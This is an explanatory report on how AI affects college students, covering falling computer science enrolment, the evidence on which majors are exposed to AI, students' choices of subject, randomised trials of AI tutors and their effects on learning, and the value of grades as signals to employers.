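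The results can't be broken down by subject because the monthly survey doesn't record what graduates studied. It does record occupations, but for unemployed people that means their last job. An unemployed computer science graduate who had only waited tables would be listed as a waiter, and one who had never worked would have no occupation listed.

The Dallas Fed split the same survey by occupation and by age, into workers aged 20 to 24 and those aged 25 to 55, which can reveal a decline not visible in the overall figures. For the younger group in the most exposed occupations, the share of employment fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, but there was little sign of widespread disruption.

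The average is the less useful of the two figures for a student. The Census results are somewhat reassuring for nursing students, whatever happens to the national rate. Computer science students can expect a harder start than earlier classes had, though they have a good chance of finding work in the field. A steady unemployment rate for all graduates doesn't mean that computer science graduates are getting the jobs they trained for.

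## Should students change what they study?

Computer science graduates face a harder start to their careers, and many American students have responded by avoiding the subject, though they haven't avoided AI-exposed subjects in general. Whether the students who avoided computer science chose well depends mostly on how many programmers employers will want in about 2030, and today's job market is a poor guide to that.

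### The fall in computer science

The National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit organisation, collects enrolment records from nearly all American colleges. Its Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. Enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges and 4.3% at two-year colleges. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, so a drop in student numbers doesn't explain the fall in computing.

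Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that enrolment in these programmes fell over two years by 18.4% among undergraduates and 27.1% among graduate students. If undergraduate enrolment fell by 12% in the second year, it fell by about 7% in the first, so the decline has sped up. The graduate figure is harder to link to AI, because new caps on graduate student loans took effect this academic year. Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, report that master's enrolment fell by 3.7% across all subjects. Only about 46% of institutions had reported by then, so the final figures, due in January, will probably differ somewhat.

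The decline follows a long boom. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), four-year computer science programmes had 148,886 students in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. If enrolment fell by another 12.4% in 2026, about 181,000 students remain, still a fifth more than in 2018.

A fall in total enrolment can hide a much larger fall in new students. Suppose a department has 100 students, 25 in each of four years. If the 25 seniors graduate, nobody else leaves, and the total drops to 88, only 13 new students have arrived, about half the usual number. In practice, some of the decline comes from older students who switched majors or dropped out, but new enrolment could plausibly fall by about half. MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors and 34 juniors majoring in computer science.

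AI can't account for all of the decline in computer science enrollment. The number of computer science majors at Dartmouth College peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Mehran Sahami, who chairs the department at Stanford, told MarketWatch that students were reacting to layoffs at large technology companies as well as to the idea that AI will write more of the code. Some students also left college instead of switching to a safer subject. National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0% of the computer science students who started a bachelor's degree in 2024 were still in college a year later, the lowest share among the ten largest fields. In engineering it was 93.1%.

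### Have students left exposed subjects in general?

*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called a June 2026 analysis by the investment bank Goldman Sachs the first statistically significant evidence of students changing subjects in response to AI. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, had used the same Clearinghouse records and found students "flocking towards" the degrees most exposed to AI.

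Both scored each major by the jobs its graduates take, as Orr and colleagues did for the Census Bureau, but their methods differed in other ways. Durden (2026) quotes Goldman's account of its method at length in *20 College Majors Most Exposed To AI Job Disruption*.

| | Goldman Sachs | EIG |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Risk that AI displaces workers | Tasks that AI could speed up |
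| When researchers observed graduates' jobs | 2022–2024 | 2009–2019 |
| Which students | Four-year undergraduates | Undergraduates and graduate students |
| Engineering | Lower risk | High exposure |
| Main comparison | 2025–26 with the year before | 2025 with 2017 |
| Result | Down over 1% in high-risk majors with weak job growth, up about 3% in low-risk majors with strong job growth | Up 8% in the most exposed degrees |

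The starting year matters because computing enrolment boomed between 2017 and 2024. A subject can lose students for a year or two and still be well above its 2017 level, so a long comparison can hide a recent decline. Goldman found no significant link between risk and enrolment before 2024–25.

How engineering is classified matters just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computer science has 200,000 students and loses 8% of them, engineering has 300,000 and gains 3%, and business has 400,000 and gains 2%. If all three are classed as exposed, the exposed group gains 1,000 students, which is almost no change. If engineering is classed as safe instead, the exposed group loses 8,000 students, or 1.3%, even though students made the same choices.

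EIG also compared majors for 2024 to 2025 alone, and that result is closer to Goldman's than the headline suggests. More exposed majors tended to grow less, though the relationship narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The estimated slope of −17.17 (standard error 8.97) implies that a major scoring 0.1 higher on exposure grew about 1.7 percentage points less, with a plausible range from 3.5 points less to no difference.

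Goldman's result is also weaker than it sounds because the majors that shrank combined high AI risk with weak recent job growth. Students may have been avoiding subjects with poor job prospects, whatever the cause. Not all students moved away from AI, either. The National Student Clearinghouse reports rapid growth in data science and data analytics, which had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, although Goldman ranks the closely related field of statistics among the riskiest.

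The autumn 2026 figures strengthen the evidence that students are turning away from computing, a shift EIG never disputed. EIG would be wrong about the broader trend if business, economics and other exposed subjects also began to lose students.

### Leaving an exposed subject

The Census results by major support the obvious advice to leave a subject that AI threatens. Graduates of the most exposed tenth of majors have lost the most in employment and pay since 2022. Switching is also easier for first- and second-year students than for people who have already graduated.

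It is hard to know which major to switch to. Axios' *The big college major rethink* describes Burton Baecker, a student at the University of California, Davis, who started in accounting, realised that AI could do much of his classwork, and added finance. But Goldman also gives elevated risk scores to majors that lead to professional and business services, including finance, so he may have reduced his risk less than he thinks. Meanwhile, accounting firms were still recruiting heavily, according to Casey Evans, the interim dean of American University's business school, who said demand exceeded supply.

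Baecker's reasoning is common but not quite sound. AI can do much of the coursework in nearly every subject because coursework consists largely of codified knowledge. Its ability to complete an accounting exercise doesn't show that it can do an accountant's job, though it is a reason to worry about the first year of that job.

Some of the safer subjects also have limited room. Lichtenberg points out that nursing programmes can take only so many students. A student who leaves computer science for nursing may therefore face a competitive application as well as the cost of extra years.

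### Staying and learning to use AI

The opposite advice is to stay and become the person who knows how to use the new tools. Jack Zemke, a computer science student at Tulane University, had sent out hundreds of job applications and received few responses. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI among its staff after he described a group project, an AI-powered search tool, at an engineering conference. A year later he moved to an AI start-up.

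Other graduates who stayed have done worse. Damia Sargent finished her degree in 2026 at Neumont University, a small for-profit institution in Utah. She told MarketWatch that she was working as a fast-food cashier in Texas while looking for a job as a web developer and paying off $96,000 of student debt. Two cases can't show which outcome is typical. Frank and colleagues' study is better evidence that staying isn't hopeless. It found that graduates with more exposed courses got jobs sooner, but the effect was tiny.

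Zemke's advantage also came partly from being early. A firm needs only one or two people to introduce AI, and if every graduate can use the tools, the skill no longer sets any of them apart. The tools also keep getting easier to use, so a technique that takes special skill now may later be built in as a default.

Some evidence suggests that general skills pay better. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied 1.6 million spells of training in American public programmes from 2012 to 2023. People from AI-exposed occupations who trained for other highly exposed work later earned about $1,040 more a quarter, 29% less than the gain for those who pursued more general skills, which works out at about $1,460. Most of the benefit came in recent years, when employers were short of workers. The participants were job-seekers, and nearly all of them trained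 before generative AI arrived, so the result is only suggestive for students.

Students who stay in computer science may at least get a better education if classes become less crowded. In early 2024, nearly 1,200 students at the University of Michigan were taking one core computing course, and a teaching assistant told MarketWatch that he had to limit each student to five minutes of help. Williams College in Massachusetts used to turn many students away from its introductory courses but no longer has to.

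### Choosing a broad subject

A third group of advisers recommends the liberal arts because they expect employers to want people who can think critically and deal with other people. In CBS News' *Why the liberal arts can help young Americans prepare*, Arun Gupta, who runs an organisation that recruits people into public service, says AI "is coming after IQ, not EQ". Leah Belsky, OpenAI's vice-president of education, told Axios that employers would look for transferable skills such as critical thinking and collaboration.

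Hollingsworth and Forster report that recent graduates in philosophy, art history and ethnic studies now have higher employment rates than those in computer science. At least two things could explain this reversal. Humanities graduates may have skills that AI lacks, and there are fewer of them than before. The Burning Glass Institute's *How Changing College Majors Are Reshaping the Future Workforce* shows that the number of students majoring in liberal arts and humanities fell by nearly 30% between 2018 and 2023, while the number in computing grew. Employment rates also count any job, however badly paid.

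The argument from judgment has a weakness too, because employers mostly look for judgment in senior staff, and a new philosophy graduate has no more experience than a new programmer. Gupta's distinction also depends on AI staying weak at communication, but language models already communicate fairly well.

Interest in a subject may be the best reason to study it. Sammy White, a dramatic writing student at New York University, told Axios that if AI is going to affect everything, he might as well study what he loves. Forecasts of which subjects are safe are so unreliable that interest deserves more weight, because the student can be sure of it. A student who won't graduate with $96,000 of debt can act on that reasoning more easily.

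### Training for hands-on work

Keon Davis was studying marketing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison when ChatGPT came out. During a summer internship, he watched it automate tasks he had been doing, such as writing outreach emails. A few months before finishing his degree, he joined Teach for America, which places graduates in schools, partly because of that experience, according to Yoder's *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (2026). He is now in his third year teaching eight- and nine-year-olds in New York.

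Teach for America's enrolment rose 43% between 2022 and 2025. Teachers of Tomorrow, another teacher-training programme, received 30% more applications in 2026 than in 2025, and its chief executive says many applicants expected AI to eliminate their previous jobs. The number of people aged 24 and under in registered apprenticeships, which combine paid work with classes, rose 20% between 2022 and 2024. AI may explain some of this growth, but office hiring also peaked in 2022, so teaching and the trades faced unusually strong competition for young people that year.

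The financial case for an apprenticeship is simple. Marketplace's *AI is pushing young people toward the trades* (2025) describes Hancock, a graduate who found no career through university and is now being paid to learn a trade, with a guaranteed job at the end. Hsu (2026) reports in *She went to college to become a social worker* that apprenticeships are attracting other college graduates too. These graduates have already paid for a degree, an expense that school-leavers avoid by going straight into a trade.

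Promoters of the trades tend to choose encouraging examples. Jason Altmire, who heads an association of career colleges, told Axios that all 24 students who finished a welding course at a Philadelphia high school in one year got jobs paying $50,000 or more (*Gen Z is building an AI-resistant college backup plan*, 2026). One class of 24 is little evidence of what would happen if thousands of schools offered similar courses.

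Much of the current demand for electricians comes from building data centres for AI. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the electricians' union that electrical work accounts for 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data centre. Building one takes far more electricians than running it, so this demand depends on companies continuing to build. A student who trains as an electrician to escape AI may therefore depend on the AI boom more than an accounting student does. Housing, solar installations and the retirement of older tradespeople reduce this risk because they also create demand for electricians.

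In *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of This*, Wangers (2026) objects that telling displaced office workers to learn a trade ignores how hard it is, financially and emotionally, to start again. Students have less to give up than a 45-year-old with a mortgage, so the objection applies less strongly to them.

### When everyone follows the same news

One problem with all four kinds of advice is that their value changes as more people follow them. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman described this in the 1970s in studies of engineers, lawyers and physicists. High salaries attract students to a field, and when those students graduate about four years later, they push salaries down. That discourages the next group of students, and a shortage follows. Economists call this a cobweb model because the path of salaries and class sizes on a supply-and-demand chart looks like a web.

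The following numbers are invented. A profession takes on 50,000 graduates a year at a starting salary of $60,000, until demand jumps and the salary rises to $80,000. Each extra 1,000 graduates lowers the salary by $1,000. Students look only at the current salary, and each $1,000 above the old level attracts another 500 of them. With graduates *N* in thousands and salary *W* in thousands of dollars:

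$$W_t = 130 - N_t \qquad\qquad N_{t+4} = 50 + 0.5\,(W_t - 60)$$

| Year | Graduates | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | $80,000 |
| 4 | 60,000 | $70,000 |
| 8 | 55,000 | $75,000 |
| 12 | 57,500 | $72,500 |

Students who enrol in year 0 expect $80,000 and get $70,000. Those who enrol in year 4, discouraged by the lower salary, get $75,000. The swings halve each time, and the salary settles at about $73,300. If each extra $1,000 in expected salary attracted 1,500 students instead of 500, the class graduating in year 4 would have 80,000 people earning $50,000, and the swings would keep growing.

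Goldman's economists think students may be reacting to AI faster than earlier students did to past changes, because the threat is so prominent in the news. In this model, a stronger shared reaction makes the swings worse.

Student interest in computing has fallen and recovered before. Technology shares crashed in 2000, but the number of American bachelor's degrees in computing kept rising until 2004, when it reached about 59,000, because students who had enrolled during the boom were still finishing. It then fell to about 38,000 in 2009. Computer science later became the most sought-after major in the country. Amy Csizmar Dalal, who chairs the computer science department at Carleton, remembers that recovery and expects another.

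Computing enrolment peaked in 2024, so large classes will probably keep graduating until about 2028. Hollingsworth and Forster attribute the 7.1% unemployment rate among recent computing graduates partly to the number of students who enrolled in the good years. A student who starts in 2026 should graduate in 2030 alongside far fewer others. Aaron Reed, Neumont's chief executive, argues that falling enrolment could eventually create a shortage of graduates, though his college has an interest in attracting students.

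After 2000, firms still needed people to write code, so the comparison fails if AI permanently reduces the need for junior programmers. In the example, if AI has lowered the salary employers will offer by $20,000 by year 8, whatever the size of the class, that year's 55,000 graduates earn $55,000 instead of $75,000. That is less than the crowded class before them earned, so avoiding the crowd hasn't helped them. If interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom caused most of the early losses, part of the slump should pass, but the part that AI has added since about 2024 may not.

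Students may also be less short-sighted than Freeman's model assumes. The economists Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen argued in 2004 that engineering students respond to long-term career prospects, not just the latest salaries. That would make the swings smaller, but students can look ahead only if decent forecasts exist, and forecasts of programming work in 2030 range from a shortage of programmers to almost no work for them.

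Students who chose computer science for the salary have the best reason to leave, because that salary is now much less certain. Other students leaving does not harm those who like the subject and do well at it, and may help them.

### What universities offer

Universities have mostly responded by teaching AI to all students. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that Purdue University has a new AI graduation requirement and that Ohio State University requires "AI fluency", with hands-on workshops. Virginia Commonwealth University has created an AI minor for students outside computer science. Faith Maeba, a psychology student there, is taking it because she wants to study workplace behavior, which AI is changing.

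These courses also benefit universities. Many departments hired staff during the boom and now have more instructors than they need, and tenured computer scientists can't easily be moved to other subjects. Northwestern University, which doubled its computer science staff, is now teaching more students from other subjects and making its AI courses easier for them to enter. It is also trying to hire three more professors. The courses may still be good, but universities' interest in giving surplus instructors students to teach is a reason to ask for evidence that they work.

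So far there is hardly any evidence that requiring students to take an AI course helps them find work. Universities say that most of their computing graduates eventually find jobs, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI, but this doesn't show that an AI course helped them. No published study seems to compare graduates who had to take such a course with similar graduates who didn't. The students covered by Purdue's AI requirement haven't finished their degrees yet. When they do, their first jobs and pay could be compared with those of earlier classes and of graduates from similar universities without a requirement.

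Work placements address the problem more directly, because they give students some of the experience that junior jobs used to provide. Hollingsworth and Forster report that colleges are experimenting with internships designed around particular businesses. Colleges can require placements, but they depend on employers to offer them, and Lichtenberg notes that AI is eliminating internships along with entry-level jobs.

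Combining a degree with a paid job avoids part of that difficulty, since the student is already working. Fain (2026) reports in *No-Regrets Bets* that degree apprenticeships at EDvance College help early childhood educators earn more. This is one of the few measured gains, and it is in a job that few people expect AI to take soon. Nobody has yet shown the same for apprentice accountants or programmers, whose employers would have to pay them for work that AI can increasingly do.

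## Does AI that does coursework replace learning?

A degree in any subject helps students only if they learn from it or if employers believe they have. Having a chatbot write their essays can undermine both, but having it explain the reading may help them learn more than they would in class alone. Researchers have tested both uses and found gains as well as losses. The results seem to depend more on whether students still do the thinking than on whether they have AI.

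### Practice that AI removes and practice that it adds

Pessimists argue that people build skill by struggling through exercises, so a student who hands the exercises to AI may get the same marks without building the skill. By the end of the degree, this student can do little that an employer's own AI can't, and may not notice when the AI is wrong. That leaves the graduate below what Garicano calls the supervision threshold, at a time when firms may be offering fewer junior jobs in which to catch up.

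Optimists point out that most students get little individual help. A lecturer with 200 students can't check each one's working every evening. Tutoring by a person is among the most effective ways to teach. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts its average benefit at about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to ahead of about 62% of it. But intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, while an extra conversation with a chatbot costs almost nothing.

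To find out whether AI replaces learning, researchers have to take it away and then test what students can do. Better homework isn't enough evidence, because a student can use AI to hand in excellent work without learning anything.

### Worse results once the AI is gone

The best-known warning comes from high-school mathematics classes in Turkey. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided nearly 1,000 students into three groups. One practised with textbooks and notes, one could ask a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for anything, including the answers, and one used a version that gave teacher-designed hints but withheld the answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

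During practice, students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those given hints scored 127% higher. On the exam, the unrestricted group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the hint group did about as well as the textbook group.

The hints prevented the harm, but students who got them learned no more than students who used a textbook. Their practice scores had more than doubled, yet they did no better on the exam. A school that judged the two chatbots only by homework would have considered both very successful.

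In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among professional programmers. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

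*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reports a result that is unfavorable to a company that sells a coding assistant, which makes the result more credible. But the study covers one short session, and a programmer who used the library every day might soon catch up.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants worked on logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, and then without it again. Participants improved less when AI replaced their own reasoning. However, they chose how much help to ask for, so those who relied on AI most may have been struggling already.

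### Gains that lasted

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. All of them then took a test without AI, and a week later they came back for another test and essay, also without AI. The researchers hadn't told them there would be more tests.

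On the first test, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. Their unaided essays were also somewhat better.

The first result probably overstates the benefit, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of that test. Leaving out those who admitted doing so reduces the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. Both groups also had the same amount of time and used nearly all of it. At home, a student might let AI finish the essay in ten minutes and stop there, and this experiment wasn't designed to measure how that would affect learning.

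In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke found a similar gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students preparing for an exam. Some students could use an AI tutor only after reading on their own, while others could use it throughout. Those with access throughout did 0.21 standard deviations better than those who had to read first, the opposite of what the Turkish results suggest.

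One possible reason is that the students in this experiment had no exercises to hand in. They earned money for doing well on the exam, so the tutor could help them understand the text but had no assignment to complete for them. The Turkish students had a set of problems that the unrestricted chatbot would solve. If that is the reason, restrictions on chatbots matter most when students have an assignment to finish.

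These experiments were short. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. Google sells Gemini, but the trial was randomised, and it is useful because most of the evidence comes from rich countries.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest university trial, which lasted three semesters and included 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics, data analysis and forecasting. Each instructor designed an AI tool for their class. Some built simulated clients for students to interview, and many built coaches that answered a question with another question. Classes were then randomly assigned to use their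 tool immediately or wait a term.

Li and colleagues measured learning with supervised, in-person exams. They compared each class's results with the same instructor's earlier results in the same course, then compared the change in AI classes with that in classes still waiting for AI. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the AI classes, enough to move a median student ahead of about 60% of the class. The plausible range is wide, from 0.02 to 0.51. Attendance and other signs of engagement didn't change.

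The instructors had volunteered and each written a proposal before the draw, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. They also knew whether their class was using the tool. Instructors usually write their own exams, and an enthusiastic one could unintentionally favour questions that suited the tool.

### Tutors that few students used

The trials in Tennessee and Maryland tested what happens when schools give ordinary students an AI tutor and hope they will use it. Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor in the online learning service Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Within each school, grades were randomly assigned to use it during daily sessions for pupils who were behind in mathematics. Khanmigo asked guiding questions instead of giving answers.

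Pupils assigned to the programme gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or 0.14 if they took part for the full year. Earlier estimates of the gains from Khan Academy practice without AI are about the same, so the practice alone could explain these gains. Almost all pupils tried the tutor, but the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised and used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages pupils sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

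A comparable trial at the University of Maryland seemed to show serious harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an optional AI assistant, based on the instructor's own materials, to their course websites in autumn 2025. The trial covered 2,379 students in courses with and without the assistant. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant, a drop that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

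But only about 15% of students with access used the assistant even once. If it harmed only its users, the average loss among them would have to be

$$\frac{0.37}{0.15} \approx 2.5$$

standard deviations. That would drop a middling student into the bottom 1% of the class, and about 40% of the users had opened the assistant for just one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, considers the large losses implausible for this reason.

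The assistant could have harmed students who never opened it. For example, students who heard their instructor promote an official AI tool may have felt freer to use ChatGPT. Chance differences between instructors could also explain the result. The trial included thousands of students but only 30 instructors, so a few strict markers or courses with fewer online quizzes could shift the averages. Across all courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 and not significant at the 5% level. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings. The university is holding off on a wider launch.

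The 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning. The low take-up and the kinds of requests students made are more informative. Nearly three-quarters of the requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

| Experiment | Learners | What they could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
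| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high-school students | A chatbot that gave answers | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high-school students | A chatbot that gave hints | No clear difference on the exam |
| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers | A coding assistant | 50% on a quiz, against 67% without AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | American undergraduates | Any AI tool, for a fixed time | Up 0.21 SD a week later |
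| Fischer and colleagues | University students | An AI tutor for exam preparation | Up 0.23 SD |
| Google DeepMind | Students in Sierra Leone | Gemini, in lessons led by teachers | Up 0.26 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Students at 19 universities | Tools their instructors designed | Up 0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Tennessee middle-school pupils | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
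| Liu and colleagues | Maryland undergraduates | An optional course assistant | Final grades down 0.37 SD |

*SD: standard deviations.*

### Who does the thinking

Contractor and Reyes explain how the same tool can help one student and harm another. In their model, a student divides effort between research (*r*) and writing (*w*), and cares about both knowledge (*K*) and the quality of the essay (*Q*). In simplified form, the student chooses the effort that maximises

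$$a\,K(r,w) + b\,Q(w,K) - C(r,w)$$

where *C* is the cost of the effort, and *a* and *b* are how much the student values knowledge and the essay. AI used as a tutor makes each hour of research produce more knowledge. AI that writes the essay fixes *Q* at whatever the AI can manage, so the student's own work no longer improves it. The only reason left to make an effort is *a*, the value the student places on knowing the subject. A student who cares mainly about the grade will therefore do much less work and learn much less.

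The chat logs fit this account. Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, and a week later they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the test than students without AI. Those who had it do the work submitted far better essays in the first session, but a week later their advantage was gone. That group made up only 9% of the AI users, or about seven people, so their results could easily be due to chance.

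Students who ask AI for answers may also have been less interested from the start. Experiments that steer people towards one kind of AI use avoid this problem, and Contractor and Reyes found six. In four of them, steering students towards doing their own thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference. In one of those, written advice led fewer students to paste in whole questions, but exam scores didn't rise.

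Finishing homework unusually fast may be a useful warning sign that AI is replacing learning. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes cite, AI users' loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as their classmates scored the same as them.

### Supervision, use and starting level

Teachers had a role in several of the more successful trials. In Sierra Leone they led the sessions, and in the 19-university trial they designed the tools. In British secondary schools, human tutors checked messages drafted by Google's LearnLM before pupils saw them, and approved 76.4% with little or no editing. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports that pupils in those sessions got 66% of later, harder problems right, while pupils with human tutors alone got 61% right.

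Supervision can also get students to use a tool without helping them learn. In two trials reported in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), American elementary pupils used an AI literacy tutor more when a person supported them. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the extra use didn't raise achievement.

Getting students to use educational software is an old problem. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that about 5% of students use a program as much as its makers recommend. It describes Goblins, a maths tutor that let 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. But keen pupils tend to practise more and score better anyway, so Goblins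 may not have caused the difference.

More AI use isn't always better. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a study of more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues gave some pupils AI help with mathematics practice. Those pupils attempted fewer questions and got more of them right. A week later they had at most a small advantage over the others, mainly when they had to master each skill before moving on.

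The evidence on whether AI helps weaker students most is mixed. In Sierra Leone, the stronger students gained the most. In Maryland, students with lower high-school grades were generally more likely to use the assistant, and the estimated losses were more than twice as large among students whose parents hadn't been to college. At Middlebury, AI raised scores mainly in the middle of the range.

Weaker students might gain less partly because they have to know what to ask. Khan Academy's leaders have said that students often struggled to formulate questions for the tutor. Less experienced workers may also gain less. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. If that pattern is common, AI will teach students less than it teaches people who already know a good deal.

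Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks, and only the Tennessee trial ran for two years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use show how people apply their existing skills far better than they show whether people are forming new ones. Nobody yet knows how delegating coursework to AI for four years affects graduates.

### What students worry about

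Students are aware of this danger. Contractor and Reyes asked their students how AI affects learning in college. Of those who described an effect, 69% named both a benefit and a harm. The most common benefit was that AI explains things (40% of answers), and the most common harm was that it lets students skip the work (43%).

The students were less good at judging the size of the effect. Those who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their second test score by 25.5 points, but the actual gain was 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0. Students who haven't compared their work with and without AI may therefore overestimate how much it would help, and feel more pressure to use it than the benefit justifies.

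For *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning*, Potasznik and Haehn (2026) surveyed about 20 students at the University of Massachusetts Boston, mostly in computing and engineering. 39% of the students worried that they would learn less because of AI. 61% worried that it would take the jobs they were training for, and just as many feared that a professor would punish them for using AI when they hadn't. The sample is too small to generalize from, but the survey is one of the few to ask about jobs and learning together.

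Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education*, summarise earlier surveys in which some students feared losing critical thinking and creativity by relying on AI too much. Some teachers feared the same for their students, and many worried about cheating. Still, in surveys of American science and engineering students cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), 46% used AI as a shortcut to answers, while 54% used it to support their own reasoning.

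Competition makes it harder for students to avoid using AI, because when grades are relative, each student who has AI do the work makes honest work look worse. One student in Boston was discouraged by getting lower marks than classmates who had used AI, and wondered whether not using it had been the right choice.

### What a grade tells an employer

Economists have two main explanations for why graduates earn more. In the human capital account, study makes people more skilled, and employers pay for the skill. In the signalling account, a degree mainly shows employers who was already able and hard-working. Most economists think both are partly true, and AI-written coursework reduces the value of a degree under either explanation.

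Suppose employers pay extra for a portfolio of good essays, and the extra pay is worth 200 hours of a student's time. An able student can write the portfolio in 100 hours, but a weaker one needs 300. Only the able student writes one, so employers can use portfolios to identify able students even if writing them taught the students nothing. If AI cuts the work to 10 hours for everyone, both students produce one, and employers can no longer use portfolios to tell them apart.

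Grades are unlikely to become that useless, but they can lose much of their value. Imagine 100 applicants, half of them strong. The numbers are invented:

| | Strong applicants with top grades | Weak applicants with top grades | Chance that a top grade belongs to a strong applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| With AI | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% |

Strong students lose out here even if they never use AI, because employers trust their grades less and have 75 applicants with top grades to sort through, up from 50. British employers already receive too many applications for each graduate job to interview everyone. They may rely more on a university's reputation, internships or personal contacts, which would hurt able students without these advantages.

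There are some signs that grades are rising where AI can do the work. Potasznik and Haehn compared grades before and after 2023. In the courses of two instructors who had changed nothing in response to AI, the average grade rose by 0.25 on the American four-point scale, compared with 0.01 in other instructors' courses. Two instructors are too few to prove much, but the paper also cites research at an Israeli university, where average grades in courses suited to AI were 1.5 points higher out of 100 by 2023–24. Students near the bottom gained two to three points, and failure rates fell by a third. The students may have learned more, but it is at least as likely that they got higher marks for work they couldn't have done without AI.

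Nobody seems to have measured how AI that does coursework has affected the value of degrees. CNBC and SurveyMonkey's polls on whether college is still worthwhile were too erratic to help. The closest case that has been measured is job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models, employers were willing to pay more for workers whose letters were tailored to the job, but afterwards they weren't.

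Galdin and Silbert then used a statistical model to simulate who would be hired if cover letters gave employers no information about ability. The most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Degrees should be harder to fake than letters because they take years and usually include exams. They could even matter more to employers who can't trust applications, but only if those employers still trust the university's grades.

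Supervised exams are the obvious way to keep that trust. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming website that doesn't enforce any ban on AI. Among most users, those whose practice records showed more of a pattern associated with AI use improved more slowly. This was not true of users who had qualified for elite contests where AI is forbidden. Qualifying probably selected people who had used AI to practise more and excluded those who had used it to avoid practising. Most students never enter such contests, so the result shows only that a test without AI can separate the two groups.

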